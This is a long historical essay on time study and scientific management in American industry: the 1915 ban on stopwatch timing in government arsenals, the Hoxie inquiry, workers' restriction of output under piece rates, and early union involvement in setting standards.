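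By then two of the three investigators had left Congress for the cabinet, Wilson as Secretary of Labor and Redfield as Secretary of Commerce. The later ban probably passed because the federation was persistent and the subject was easy to concede, rather than through Wilson's influence. The government was the one employer whose methods Congress could change simply by refusing to pay for them, and few voters outside the arsenals and navy yards would notice.

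### What the law forbade

The ban took the form of riders, which are provisions attached to a bill on another subject. The U.S. Congress (1915) put one into the navy's annual appropriation act, which became law on 3 March. *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915) followed a day later with nearly the same wording. To block the navy's stopwatch clause, a president would have had to veto the money for the whole navy, including two new battleships.

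Both acts restricted time study by withholding pay, without making it a crime. None of the money could go to an officer, manager, foreman or anyone else in charge of a government employee's work while he was timing that employee's job or movements "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device", or having someone else do so. The money also could not be used for premiums, bonuses or cash rewards on top of any employee's regular wages, except for suggestions that improved the running of a plant. The army's version also barred anyone from claiming payment for services performed while breaking the rule.

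A supervisor who broke the law could lose his own salary, and a worker did not have to prove that timing had harmed him. Wilson had argued in the hearings that a day's work should be fixed by consultation. Congress took away two of the employer's tools but gave workers no part in setting standards.

As worded, the riders left much of Taylor's system untouched. An arsenal could keep its planning room, tool room, route sheets and instruction cards, and an officer could still estimate how long a job should take or look up how long it had taken before. He could not time a worker with a watch or pay him more for beating the estimate. There is little record of what managers actually did. The bonus seems to have continued until the ban took effect with the new fiscal year on 1 July 1915, because the Ordnance Department printed the premiums that Watertown's employees earned that June. *Description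 of System of Administration at Watertown Arsenal* (Moody, 1916), an account by an army major, dates the end of the payments to January 1915, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Moody updated his description to July 1916, a year into the ban, which suggests that the administrative side of the system was still running.

### How long the ban lasted

A rider of this kind covers only the money in its own act, so Congress had to repeat it every year. It did so in the navy act of 29 August 1916, using the same words (U.S. Congress, 1916). Histories commonly say the renewals continued until 1949, which would mean the ban covered government work in both world wars.

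A bill from that year is consistent with the date. On 24 May 1949 Representative Fogarty introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4839* (1949), which would have given navy employees a standing prohibition. Its clause on bonuses closely follows the wording of 1915. Its clause on timing differs because it would have barred contracts with outside firms for time studies, which suggests that someone had hired consultants or was about to. Fogarty would hardly have needed the bill if he had expected the old riders to continue and work, but the bill does not prove that they had already lapsed.

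Like the navy act of 1915, the bill combines a ban on timing with a rule that the navy should not buy from private firms what its own yards could make at a reasonable cost. The people who wanted these laws evidently saw the stopwatch as one of several threats to government workers, along with the loss of their work to contractors.

### The arguments on each side

General Crozier had made most of his case against a ban in 1913, when he answered the Watertown petitions with figures on pay and output. By those figures, the ban, which was supposed to protect the workers, cost a machinist on the average bonus of 24 per cent about a fifth of his pay on bonus jobs.

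The ban also covered bonuses, which the molders had not mentioned in their 1911 letter objecting to the stopwatch. But bonuses were hard to separate from timing, because a bonus requires a standard, and if nobody may time the work, somebody has to guess at the standard, as the old rate-setters did. The bonus also made each man deal with the office on his own.

James O'Connell, the machinists' president, had made the unions' case in a circular that Taylor presented at the hearings. O'Connell wrote that Taylor wanted to replace collective bargaining with individual contracts, and that his system destroyed unions, lowered wages and made workmen suspect one another of spying. Contrary to the claim about wages, pay for bonus work at Watertown rose, although the labour cost of each job fell. Taylor's testimony largely supported the claim about bargaining, since he told the committee that bargaining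 was unnecessary and could not name a plant that had it.

Crozier had better evidence about results, at least for machinists, but the unions had the stronger argument about control. Neither Taylor's testimony nor Crozier's figures showed that workers had any protection their employer could not withdraw. Still, a ban was a blunt response to that problem. It denied the machinists something many of them seem to have wanted, and it left the molders with no more say over their work than they had before Merrick arrived.

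The unions had hoped that Congress would also set an example for private industry, but there is little sign that it did. The riders did not apply to private firms, and government shops were a small part of the movement. Watertown's entire workforce of 600 would have been about one per cent of the 63,000 factory and transport workers whom C. Bertrand Thompson counted under the system. Drury found that opposition elsewhere had barely slowed the system's adoption, but he signed his preface on 9 March 1915, five days after the army act and before the ban could have had any effect.

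## The Hoxie inquiry into time study and craft skill

Congress barred the army and navy from timing their workers without deciding whether a stopwatch could give a correct time for a job. While the ban was going through, another federal inquiry examined that question. Robert F. Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, spent more than a year on it with two assistants, visiting factories that used Taylor's system or something like it. The inquiry was an early outside audit of a system for evaluating workers. They concluded that the standard time for a job depended heavily on who set it, and that the system tended to deprive skilled workers of their trade.

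### Three investigators and thirty-five firms

Congress created the Commission on Industrial Relations in August 1912 to find out why so many American workers were discontented. Its nine members had to include at least three employers and at least three representatives of organised labour. One of the labour members was James O'Connell, the machinists' leader who had fought Taylor's system at Rock Island. Taylor gave evidence at the hearings of April 1914, where the union witnesses opposed his system almost without qualification. Because the two sides disagreed about what happened in the shops, the commission sent an investigator to visit them.

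Hoxie led the investigation. Robert G. Valentine, a Boston consultant who called himself an industrial counselor, advised him on behalf of employers. John P. Frey, who edited the molders' union journal and had gone to Watertown during the strike, advised him on behalf of labour. They examined 35 shops and consulting firms. According to the final report of the Commission on Industrial Relations (1915), Taylor, Gantt, Emerson and other authorities had picked nearly all the shops as the best examples of their work. That choice favoured scientific management, so any faults the team found were probably worse elsewhere.

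Hoxie began by writing down what each side claimed. Taylor reviewed a draft of his own claims in November 1914 and complained that Hoxie had not put enough stress on the rule of law in the shop. Taylor said that the laws time study uncovered were no more open to collective bargaining than the tensile strength of steel. Hoxie compared the claims of Taylor, Gantt and Emerson with a list of the unions' objections and listed the points in dispute. *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study of the inquiry by 廣瀬 (Hirose), describes how Hoxie then wrote a questionnaire that fills more than a hundred pages of his book *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915).

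### The judgement in a standard time

The team could test Taylor's remark about steel. If the time for a job is a physical fact, two competent observers should get roughly the same answer, and a union has nothing to negotiate. The team watched observers setting standards and found that their methods and results varied widely. In *Trade unionism in the United States*, a collection of his lectures and articles, Hoxie listed seventeen points at which somebody's judgement or motives could change the result.

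The observer had to choose which worker to time, and there was no general rule for how fast that worker should be compared with the rest of the group. Some managers based the standards on unusually fast workers while complaining constantly that their men were trying to beat the time-study man. The worker being timed had his usual reason to slow down.

The observer also decided how many readings were enough. The most ambitious managers talked of hundreds or thousands of studies for one task, but a shop that studied every variation of a complicated job could spend its whole profit on the timing. The observer then threw out readings that looked abnormally long or short, though a long reading may mean either that the worker dawdled or that the casting was rough, as some always are. He could add up the shortest readings, the average ones or something in between. Finally, he added one allowance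 for the worker's needs and another for trouble with the machine.

Taylor had claimed that these allowances were based on careful studies of fatigue, but the investigators found no fatigue studies under way in the shops. Most of the time-study men seemed either indifferent to the subject or ignorant of it.

### Two standards for one job

These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose a shop wants a standard time for drilling a hole in a bracket. An observer times a quick worker and an ordinary one on five brackets each and records the seconds for every step.

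| Step | Quick worker | Ordinary worker |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp the bracket | 22, 20, 21, 24, 23 | 26, 28, 27, 52, 27 |
| Drill the hole | 40, 41, 40, 42, 42 | 44, 45, 46, 45, 45 |
| Unclamp and put aside | 11, 12, 10, 15, 12 | 14, 15, 13, 16, 17 |

A strict observer follows Taylor and uses the quick worker's times. He takes the shortest reading for each step, because that is how long the step takes when nothing goes wrong, and gets 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 seconds. Adding 20 per cent for rest and delays gives 84 seconds per bracket, or about 343 brackets in an eight-hour day.

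A lenient observer times an ordinary worker, because most of the people who must meet the standard are ordinary. He averages the readings and keeps the 52-second one, when the clamp stuck, because clamps sometimes stick. His total is 32 + 45 + 15 = 92 seconds. Adding 25 per cent makes it 115 seconds, or about 250 brackets a day.

Both men could defend every step, but the strict standard requires 37 per cent more work than the lenient one. The ordinary worker needs 87 seconds a bracket, so he would miss the strict standard even if the clamp never stuck and he never rested. The quick worker could finish a day's task under the lenient standard in a little over five hours. If the choices are changed one at a time, starting with the worker, the change of worker accounts for half of the gap.

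The number of readings also matters. An observer who stopped after three brackets would not have seen the clamp stick. The strict observer's 70 seconds is less than the quick worker took for any of the five brackets, because it combines the worker's best times for the three steps, which came from different brackets.

The argument over time study is about how the observer used the readings, not the readings themselves. Taylor wanted to keep that use out of bargaining. Hoxie's team called time study as practised "the special sport of individual judgment and opinion" and thought it absurd to treat the resulting tasks as facts that nobody could properly dispute. Hoxie did accept most of Taylor's claims about machines and materials. An engineer can test the best speed for a cutting tool, and another can check it.

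The investigators still thought that time study could be fairer than the usual ways of setting a day's work, especially for routine, repeated jobs. Time study needed an observer with exceptional knowledge, judgement and tact, who could arbitrate between employer and worker. The observers they met were usually a kind of clerk, paid little more than a good mechanic, with no say in how the shop was run. A worker who thought his standard unfair had to prove it under rules that the employer had made and called scientific.

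### What the office learned

Taylor meant his planning office to collect the knowledge that workmen had always passed on by word of mouth. Managers in the more advanced shops were collecting it, and Hoxie's team described how this affected the skilled trades.

Specialised foremen took over the preparation and other side work that had been part of a craftsman's job. Time study split the rest into smaller tasks. The bonus tended to keep a man on one task, because he and his employer both lost money when he moved to one he had not practised. With the instructions on file, managers saw little reason to train apprentices, except a few who would become foremen.

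The team saw old crafts breaking up, with the craftsmen having to choose between leaving and becoming specialists. Some employers said that if they lost everyone but the managers and a small core of staff, they could be making money again within three months with "green hands". (Call centres now make a similar transfer with AI tools that pass on skilled agents' knowledge.)

This threatened the craft unions as well as their members. A craft union protects wages by fixing one rate for one kind of work and letting nobody undercut it. An employer who keeps redesigning the work can always create a job that no agreed rate covers. Hoxie (1916), in *Why Organized Labor Opposes Scientific Management*, concluded that the principles of the unions and the managers were incompatible, because the unions depended on fixed, uniform conditions and the managers on constant change.

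The losses fell mainly on craftsmen. The team found that less skilled workers were more efficient, and generally better paid, under the system than ever before. Hoxie expected wages to level out but could not say whether they would level up or down.

Taylor replied, much as he had told Congress, that his system trained each man for the highest grade of work he could do. He compared the modern workman to a surgeon, who follows strict instruction yet is no narrower than the frontiersman who had to be his own doctor, carpenter and lawyer. The comparison is weak because a surgeon spends years learning his whole field and keeps that knowledge himself.

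Taylor's own figures are better evidence, though they can be read as showing either upgrading or deskilling. In *Shop Management*, Taylor wrote that the full benefit of specialised foremen would come only when nearly all the machines were run by "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments", who were cheaper. By his account, about 95 per cent of the men on bonus at Bethlehem Steel's roughing machines, which make the first heavy cuts, had started as labourers, compared with about 25 per cent on the finishing machines. Labourers who learned to run a lathe had moved up, but the job had come to need less skill.

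The inquiry's findings on training gave Taylor some support, since many workers in the better shops received more careful instruction than they could have had elsewhere. But the team found no method of matching men to jobs beyond trial and error, and managers tended to regard a man as rightly placed once he completed his set task. Few workers rose into management, and the rewards for ideas were usually trivial. In one shop the investigators saw an automatic machine that did the work of several people. The workman who invented it had received a raise from 17 to 22 cents an hour.

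### Was the inquiry fair?

In a 1916 review, the economist Charles Mixter called both of Hoxie's assistants out-and-out labour men and complained that Hoxie had judged Taylor's principles by visiting places that did not practise them. Chris Nyland renewed the charge of bias in *Taylorism, John R. Commons, and the Hoxie Report* (1996). Like Mixter, he objected to Valentine's role as management's representative.

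Valentine was the weak point in the team, because he was not the most natural choice to defend Taylor against the unions. In *The Functions of the Industrial Counselor*, an address to a meeting of scientific managers, Valentine (1914) said that he had started from a belief in their system and in "absolute democracy in group action". He was hardly an out-and-out labour man, but his views were mixed, whereas Frey's support for the molders was not.

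The complaint that Hoxie went to the wrong shops is less convincing, because the system's leaders had picked them. His team also rejected some of the unions' charges against the system. They found discipline milder than in other non-union shops, and they did not think workers were generally driven too fast, although they saw clear cases of it, particularly among girls and women.

Part of the trouble was how the findings reached the public. Hirose points out that the commission never adopted Hoxie's book, later known as the Hoxie Report. The commission split five to four, and only the chairman and the three labour members signed the report in which its research director, Basil Manly, summarised the team's findings. The other five backed a different report, which did not discuss scientific management. In his summary, Manly called scientific management autocratic in practice but left out Hoxie's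 next sentence, which postponed the question of whether it had to be.

The summary ended with a call for organised labour to fight the development if necessary. Hoxie did not want to suppress it, because he thought the country could not do without the extra production. He proposed industrial education in the public schools, under public control, to restore what workers were losing in the shop.

Bias could have affected the finding about democracy more than the others. Taylor used the word to mean that managers and workers obeyed the same facts, while the unions used it to mean collective bargaining. Hoxie judged democracy by how much power workers had to voice and enforce their demands, a standard close to the unions'. The finding about time study depends much less on who made the visits, since anyone can repeat the arithmetic with different choices.

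Taylor's associates agreed in part with the Hoxie inquiry. Merrick, who had timed Hendry's pommel at Watertown, later wrote a manual of time study. Barth's foreword to Merrick (1920) complained that the idea had spread faster than its enthusiasts could absorb it. He thought that a firm that used time study without the rest of Taylor's system could not set fair rates, which left its workers with unfair rates and no way to challenge them.

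### What happened to skill

The best-known successor to Hoxie's argument is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith. Braverman thought Taylor had stated the basic principle of modern management, which is that managers separate the planning of work from the doing of it, then use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step. He quoted a molders' journal editorial, reprinted by Hoxie, which said that a craftsman treated in this way became "an animated tool of the management". Braverman extended the argument to offices, where he saw the same thing happening to clerks as had happened to machinists, and concluded that work in general was losing its skill.

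Economic historians have since tested parts of this with census and industry data. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014), Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo found that the share of craftsmen in American manufacturing fell during the nineteenth century, while the shares of machine operatives, labourers and white-collar staff grew. Rowena Gray's *Taking Technology to Task* (2013) found a similar pattern between 1880 and 1940. Factories that adopted electricity needed more clerical, numerical and planning skills and relatively fewer of the mid-range jobs that depended on dexterity. These results support Braverman about the craftsman in the factory.

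They do not support him about work as a whole. Katz and Margo found that from 1850 to the early twentieth century, the share of low-skilled jobs in the whole economy fell, the share of middle-skilled jobs held steady and the share of high-skilled jobs grew. The trend was not uniform even inside factories. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), studied American industries from 1909 to 1929. Industries with more capital per worker and more purchased electricity paid their manual workers better, and by 1940 their manual workers were also more educated. Goldin and Katz linked this to continuous and large-batch processes, in which a few workers look after expensive equipment.

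Braverman disputed such figures. Census officials classed machine operatives as "semi-skilled", although many learned the job in weeks, and farm labourers as unskilled, although they knew a great many tasks. When people left farms for factories, the statistics therefore recorded a gain in skill that might not have been real. This fair objection to counting job titles weakens the finding about the whole economy, but it does not apply to the growth of clerical and professional work, which needed more schooling. The gains also went largely to people other than those who had lost. A craftsman's daughter might find a clerk's job, but that did little for a craftsman of fifty whose trade was disappearing.

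None of these studies isolates the effect of Taylor's system, which was probably small. C. Bertrand Thompson counted about 43,000 factory workers under the system, roughly 0.6 per cent of the seven million wage earners in American manufacturing in 1914. The decline of the craftsman had also begun decades before Taylor started timing workers, as machines and the division of labour spread.

Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, found that firms' actual practices bore only a superficial resemblance to the system Taylor and his disciples described. He saw scientific management mainly as a way to coordinate a factory, developed from earlier methods, and less as a solution to the labour problem. This counts against Braverman where he treated Taylor's books as a description of the workplace. Braverman could reply that later managers followed Taylor's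 principles without using his name, but that would need evidence from those later workplaces.

Hoxie's team had also found that even the showpiece shops applied the system incompletely, so their account of the crafts was partly a forecast of what would happen if managers applied it fully. They saw craftsmen in some shops lose their trades, and the later statistics confirm that craft work shrank as a share of factory jobs. Their fear that almost anyone off the street could compete for almost any workman's job has not come true.

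## Piecework shops where workers hid their speed

Hoxie's investigators assumed that a worker would slow down when someone timed him, and Taylor had built his system to defeat such tricks. From the late 1920s, several researchers studied these tricks, three of them by taking factory jobs. They found workers who stopped at an agreed output, misled time-study men and hid finished parts under their benches. Many of these workers feared a cut in the piece rate, as the men in Taylor's shop at Midvale had.

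### What a fast week costs

Suppose a shop pays 2 cents a piece. A worker who makes 80 pieces an hour earns $1.60, and one who makes 60 earns $1.20. After a week, the office decides the price is too generous and cuts it to 1.25 cents for the faster worker, who now earns $1.00 an hour for the same 80 pieces. The table compares the faster worker, over 40-hour weeks, with one who held at 60 and kept the old price.

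| Week | Pay at 80 an hour, price cut after week 1 | Total so far | Pay at 60 an hour, no cut | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $64 | $48 | $48 |
| 2 | $40 | $104 | $48 | $96 |
| 3 | $40 | $144 | $48 | $144 |
| 4 | $40 | $184 | $48 | $192 |

The fast worker earns $16 more than the slower one in the first week and $8 less in each week after that, so he is behind overall from the fourth week. Over fifty weeks he makes a third more pieces for 16 per cent less money. This is the ratchet effect. The loss depends on the size of the cut, because at any price above 1.5 cents the fast worker would still earn more than $1.20 an hour, though for harder work. But a worker has to choose his speed before he knows whether the office will cut the price, or by how much.

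He also can't protect himself alone, because the new price applies to everyone on the job. If one person speeds up and the price is cut, those who stay at 60 drop from $1.20 an hour to 75 cents. Holding back only works if the whole group does it, so the group has a reason to punish anyone who doesn't. A newcomer who plans to leave within three weeks has the most to gain from going fast.

The employer can lose too. Suppose the machine and the building cost him $1.20 an hour. At 60 pieces an hour, each piece costs him 2 cents in wages and 2 cents in overhead. At 80 pieces an hour and the same piece rate, each would cost 3.5 cents, so he would save money without cutting the rate. Cutting it lowers the cost to 2.75 cents, but once workers expect a cut, he is back at 60 pieces an hour and 4 cents each. He would do better to promise never to cut the rate, if workers believed him, but he is most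 tempted to break that promise just after they have shown him their speed.

### Mathewson's eleven jobs

Stanley Mathewson, executive director of the Chamber of Commerce in Springfield, Ohio, investigated whether workers without a union deliberately held back output. He took eleven jobs in two industrial centres, lived with working families and described each day in a letter to an associate. Six other workers sent him similar reports from elsewhere. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) summarised the resulting book, *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers*. Mathewson's team talked to about 350 workers and 65 executives and recorded 223 cases in 105 establishments. They excluded laziness and counted only cases where someone clearly meant to hold back.

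In one department of a large tyre plant, pieceworkers had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day. The company cut the rate at once, and the men concluded that $7 was the most it would pay and took care not to earn more. In another department the limit was $9. At 10 cents a piece that meant 90 pieces, so the men stopped at 90 and warned every new man to do the same.

Workers who made more than the limit often hid the surplus, which they called a "bank", and handed it in on a day when a machine broke down or the material was bad. Employers were likely to dismiss a man they caught holding back finished work. In one machine plant, a gang told the inspector each day how much to report. Once they miscalculated and reported about 5 per cent too much, and the time-study man immediately cut their rates.

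News of a coming time study travelled quickly through a plant, and workers slowed down before the observer arrived and while he watched. Some foremen even showed their men how to spoil the timing. Time study was meant to collect workers' knowledge, but it gave them a reason to hide the better methods they discovered. They used these methods to reach the day's limit early and then killed time, so the office never learned about the improvement.

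Workers paid by the hour also had reason to hide their speed. A man who inspected roller bearings said that whenever he met a new demand, the managers asked for another hundred a day. An experienced coworker told him that they would never stop. The inspector also noticed that when someone reached a high figure and then fell back, the managers asked him to stay at his highest. Workers who sped up therefore had to meet a higher quota for the same wage.

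About two-thirds of the executives said they had once had output restriction but had cured or nearly cured it, usually by paying group bonuses. Mathewson found this puzzling, because many of his cases came from their plants. They also said they did not cut rates, but their workers told him they did. One experienced executive defended rate cuts, saying that a drill-press operator learns his job quickly, and that if he could earn as much as a toolmaker, nobody would spend years learning to make tools. An employer with that view will cut a rate even when the output is profitable.

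Mathewson warned that his team was looking for restriction of output and that "people usually find what they seek". His 223 cases therefore cannot show what share of workers held back, and he mentioned others who overworked. But the cases are good evidence that the practice was not confined to a few badly run shops. Nelson points out that Mathewson found the same attitudes at General Motors and Westinghouse, which were known for advanced management, as in smaller and less modern plants.

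The economist William Leiserson, who wrote a chapter for the book, questioned whether the workers' behavior was unusual, since manufacturers also limit output when extra goods would only lower the price. He thought the workers' limits did more damage because they had to be secret, and he wanted employers and workers to set standards together openly.

### The bank wiring room

The most famous study of output restriction comes from the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where Western Electric made telephone equipment. Researchers there had tried for years to find the best rest periods and working hours. *Management & the Worker*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the classic book about the research, describes the results as contradictory and disappointing. In November 1931 the researchers moved an ordinary group of men (nine wiremen, three solderers and two inspectors) into a separate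 room and tried to change as little else as possible. An observer sat with them for about half a year, and an interviewer talked to them elsewhere.

The men wired banks of terminals for telephone exchanges. The company's target, or "bogey", was 7,312 connections a day, but the men considered two finished units, or about 6,600 connections, a proper day's work. Some reached that number early and then slowed down. Output did not follow ability, since the slowest wireman scored highest on the intelligence test and third highest on the dexterity test.

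Pay depended largely on what the whole group produced, so a man who worked harder kept only a small part of what he added. The group called a man who did too much a "rate-buster", one who did too little a "chiseler", and one who told a supervisor anything harmful a "squealer". A man who worked too fast could expect ridicule or a "bing", a hard blow on the upper arm.

The men had to hide their speed in the daily record, not from an observer with a stopwatch. They reported nearly the same output every day, although the real count varied, and carried the surplus from good days over to bad ones. They also claimed extra time for stoppages that they said were not their fault. Their immediate supervisor knew much of this and let it pass.

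Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric, who wrote up the study in *Management and the Worker* (1939), thought the limit on output mainly served to protect the group from outside interference. They did not think the men were deliberately protecting their pay. The men talked about rate cuts but had not experienced the cuts they feared.

One objection to this reading is that if holding back prevents rate cuts, men who hold back will not have seen any. Also, in 1931 and 1932 Western Electric was short of orders and was reducing hours and laying people off, and the study ended because the work ran out. A man who thought that finishing sooner would cost somebody a job was probably right. Still, both explanations can be true, and the pay rule alone does not explain why the men also turned on those who did too little, beyond the fact that slackers lived off the others'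 output.

Scholars have argued even more about the earlier Hawthorne experiments, in which a few women assembled relays. The popular lesson was that people work harder because someone is paying attention to them. Later statistical work on nearly five years of those records attributed some 90 per cent of the variation in output to measured causes, chiefly discipline, the Depression and the quality of the materials. That dispute does not directly affect the evidence about the wiremen, whose output did not jump when the observer sat down. But that evidence comes from fourteen men in one room, and nobody knows what they would have hidden from a stranger.

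### Roy's drill press

Donald Roy, a sociology student, worked as a drill operator in a machine shop near Chicago in 1944 and 1945. He recorded his own output and earnings for about ten months and published the first results in 1952 as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*. He found that operators restricted output every day, and that stopping at an agreed figure was only one of several ways they did it.

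The shop guaranteed Roy about 85 cents an hour and paid by the piece above that. Other operators soon told him never to turn in more than $1.25 worth of work an hour, because the time-study men would retime the job and cut its price. On a well-paid job, which the men called "gravy", he could reach that quota with hours to spare and then loaf. On a badly paid one, a "stinker", he loafed from the start, which the men called "goldbricking". Working flat out on a stinker might earn him 95 cents an hour, only 10 cents more than he got for loafing. Roy's hourly earnings therefore bunched near the quota and near the guarantee, with few in between.

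Men stopped early when the standard was loose and gave up when it was tight. They worked at full effort only when it fell between the two, and Hoxie had found that time study was not precise enough to set such a standard reliably.

Operators tried to make the error favor them. They worked slowly on jobs that had no price yet, because the shop paid for those by the hour. When the time-study man came, they ran the machine slower than they would later and added movements they would then drop. Roy's third article on the shop, from 1954, covers relations between the operators and other groups and is included in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a French collection of his essays. It describes how tool-crib attendants and stockmen quietly ignored management's rules so that the operators could get their tools and materials in time.

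Roy's account rests on one wartime shop and largely on one man's timesheet. In 1974 another Chicago student, Michael Burawoy, took a machine job at an engine plant that turned out to be the one Roy had studied. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he described how operators still tried to "make out", which meant beating the standard by enough to earn a good bonus without passing an informal ceiling of 140 per cent. They treated it as a game, which made the shift go faster, and judged one another by how well they played.

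Burawoy, a Marxist, argued that the game served the employer. Workers absorbed in beating the rate did not ask who had set it or why, and they had to keep producing to play. His argument suggests that not everyone who hides his speed is rebelling. It is harder to show that the game caused the men's consent, since they also had a union, a wage and few better jobs to go to. Some of today's warehouse workers play similar games with their scanners.

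### Bedaux's unit

By the 1930s, workers were often timed using a quicker version of Taylor's time study, sold by Charles Bedaux. Bedaux, a French immigrant, had learned the technique as a clerk at a chemical company in St Louis. By 1937 some 500 American firms and 225 British ones had bought his services. Steven Kreis studied the archive of the British branch in a chapter of Nelson's *A Mental Revolution* (1992).

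Bedaux claimed to measure all work in a single unit, the B, which was a minute made up partly of work and partly of rest. The harder the job, the larger the share of rest. A normal worker was supposed to produce 60 Bs an hour, and a well-run shop could expect 80. The bonus began above 60, and under the original plan the worker got three-quarters of it. The rest went to supervisors and others who supported the work, which gave the foreman a direct interest in the worker's speed. On a base wage of 60 cents an hour, a worker who reached 80 Bs generated a bonus of 20 cents and received 15 of it, so he did a third more work than normal for a quarter more pay.

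The Bedaux company set the amount of rest using a chart of effort and relaxation that it kept secret. Kreis asked former Bedaux engineers and historians in two countries for a copy, but nobody could produce one. He suspected that the chart reflected Bedaux's own observations and possibly his salesmanship. Taylor's allowance for rest had also been a guess, but he published how he reached it.

On a weekly sheet from British-American Tobacco in 1929, twelve packing and shipping operations averaged 39.8 Bs an hour, up 72 per cent from 23.2 before Bedaux's engineers came. Only one operation passed 60, and only on one day, so unless a few individuals were far above their workmates, hardly anyone earned a bonus for the extra work. Some of the rise may have come from better organisation, since the engineers also rearranged machines and materials, but the workers would have seen little of that gain.

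Between 1929 and 1939, the Ministry of Labour heard of 36 stoppages against the system in Britain. Most began over time studies, and Kreis adds that Communist agitation increased the hostility. Two stoppages, at Boulton & Paul in 1931 and at the wire-drawers Richard Johnson & Nephew in 1934, lasted more than four months. Works managers and foremen also resisted because the engineers were taking over their authority, and some tried to prove the timings wrong. The company had around 200 British clients by 1939, so at most about a fifth had a recorded stoppage. Workers at most of the client firms either accepted the system or resisted it in quieter ways.

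The Bedaux company conceded on pay, and by the late 1930s direct workers in Britain kept the whole bonus. It also dropped the letter B and told an engineer going to Joseph Lucas, a maker of car parts, never to mention Bedaux's name there. The work study continued and became the model for much of British industry.

### Du Pont pays for the numbers it asked for

The chemical company Du Pont tried Bedaux's system at at least three plants and its own versions at others. By 1938 thirty plants had incentive plans, covering 9,400 of the company's 34,000 hourly workers. John Rumm describes these plans in another chapter of Nelson's collection. Workers typically began to earn a bonus at 75 per cent of the standard. At one plant, the engineers extended the plan to workers who watched instruments, paying them for keeping temperature and pressure close to the set values.

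The early results looked good. The Organic Chemicals Department, reporting on its own policy, credited Bedaux's system with raising productivity by nearly 31 per cent and cutting labour cost from $3.47 to $2.81 a pound. Many workers liked the extra money, and some who had been left out asked to join.

At Du Pont's Dye Works, men assigned to the same job would work out together how to do it so that it paid best. A carpenter there who had at first opposed the system recalled this with some satisfaction. Some of what they did was real improvement of the kind Taylor wanted, but supervisors also found inflated reports of work done. By the 1950s, workers on the plan averaged $688 a year above their base pay, and costs had risen so far that German and Japanese dye makers were undercutting Du Pont's prices. The union refused to let managers end the plan until they raised base wages in exchange.

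Nelson names wage inflation as the reason the company cut back its incentive plans, but Rumm's evidence suggests there were other reasons too. Many departments had begun scaling back their plans by the late 1930s because employees were dissatisfied, quality or output had slipped, and the paperwork was a burden. At one plant, the payroll and accounting staff were relieved when the plan ended.

Mathewson's tyre plant cut the piece rate when earnings rose, and its men stopped at $7. Du Pont's Dye Works had the opposite problem, because it let earnings rise and some of its men reported work they had not done. Most Du Pont plants kept using time study to set standards for planning crews and judging performance, but without a bonus.

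### Where piece rates raised output

Paying by the piece can still raise output. Edward Lazear, in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates in the mid-1990s. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the gain came from the same installers doing more, and most of the rest came from the company attracting and keeping faster ones. Pay for a given worker rose by roughly 10 per cent.

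Bruce Shearer's *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (2004) reports a better-controlled test at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Shearer randomly assigned each of nine planters to some days on piece rates and others on a fixed wage, and they planted about 20 per cent more on the piece-rate days. The test was too short and too small to reveal much about the ratchet effect, since nobody was going to use those few days to reset the piece rate.

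These results are consistent with the older ones. Lazear and Shearer compared piece rates with flat pay, while Mathewson and Roy compared what pieceworkers produced with what they could have produced. Both gaps can exist in the same shop. If the worker in the example would have made 45 pieces an hour on a day wage, the employer still gets a third more output when he makes 60 on piece rates and holds back 20.

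Installing windscreens and planting trees also suit piecework because the output is easy to count and to credit to one person. Safelite made installers redo faulty jobs in their own time, so it was not worth sacrificing quality for speed. Planters and installers mostly work apart, which makes it hard to agree on a limit on output or enforce one.

In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found direct evidence that pickers on a British fruit farm held back for one another's sake. The farm had paid pickers by how their speed compared with the day's average, so each fast picker lowered everyone else's pay. When it changed to a plain piece rate, productivity rose by at least half. Under the old scheme, pickers did not hold back among tall plants that hid them from their neighbours.

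Software that times people who never meet could weaken restriction of output in the same way, but workers would still fear rate cuts. Henry Dennison, a manufacturer who wrote a chapter for Mathewson's book, thought that even the most earnest promise not to cut rates becomes worthless once workers can interpret a single case as a breach.

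## Unions that took part in setting the standards

Workers have more reason to trust an employer not to change a rate if someone else can hold him to it. Between about 1910 and the early 1930s, some American unions tried to gain that power by helping to measure the work. In joint time study, management and a union together control how observers time a job and how they turn the readings into a standard. Workers in several trades accepted standards set this way, but few employers agreed to share control, and most of the arrangements did not survive the Depression.

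### An agreement with the molders

David Van Alstyne described an early case in 1914, at the Commission on Industrial Relations hearings where Taylor also testified. The Commission on Industrial Relations (1916) listed Van Alstyne as assistant to the president of the New York, New Haven & Hartford railroad. He had made an ordinary trade agreement with the molders' and blacksmiths' union that included Harrington Emerson's system of standard times and a bonus for efficiency on top of the day's wage.

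According to his testimony, which Drury reprinted, a demonstrator showed how long each job should take. If nobody objected, that time became the standard. The shop committee could object whenever it wanted. If it could not agree with the shop's officials, Van Alstyne and the head of the union would settle the matter. He said they never had to.

Van Alstyne's agreement met two of the objections to the timing at Watertown, because a demonstrator has to do the job and the union's head had an equal voice in the final appeal. The right to object at any time also mattered, because a standard that looks fair in the first week may prove too tight when the work varies.

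The agreement also had weak points. The union committed itself to a maximum output "of which the company was to be the judge", and there was no outside arbitrator if Van Alstyne and the union's head disagreed. It is encouraging that nobody used the last appeal, but the testimony came from the employer, and workers may also fail to appeal because they expect to lose. In the passage Drury reprinted, Van Alstyne gave no figures for output, earnings or jobs, and he did not say how long the agreement lasted. Emerson's methods alone did not prevent strikes, since Nelson reports them at three American Locomotive plants where Emerson worked.

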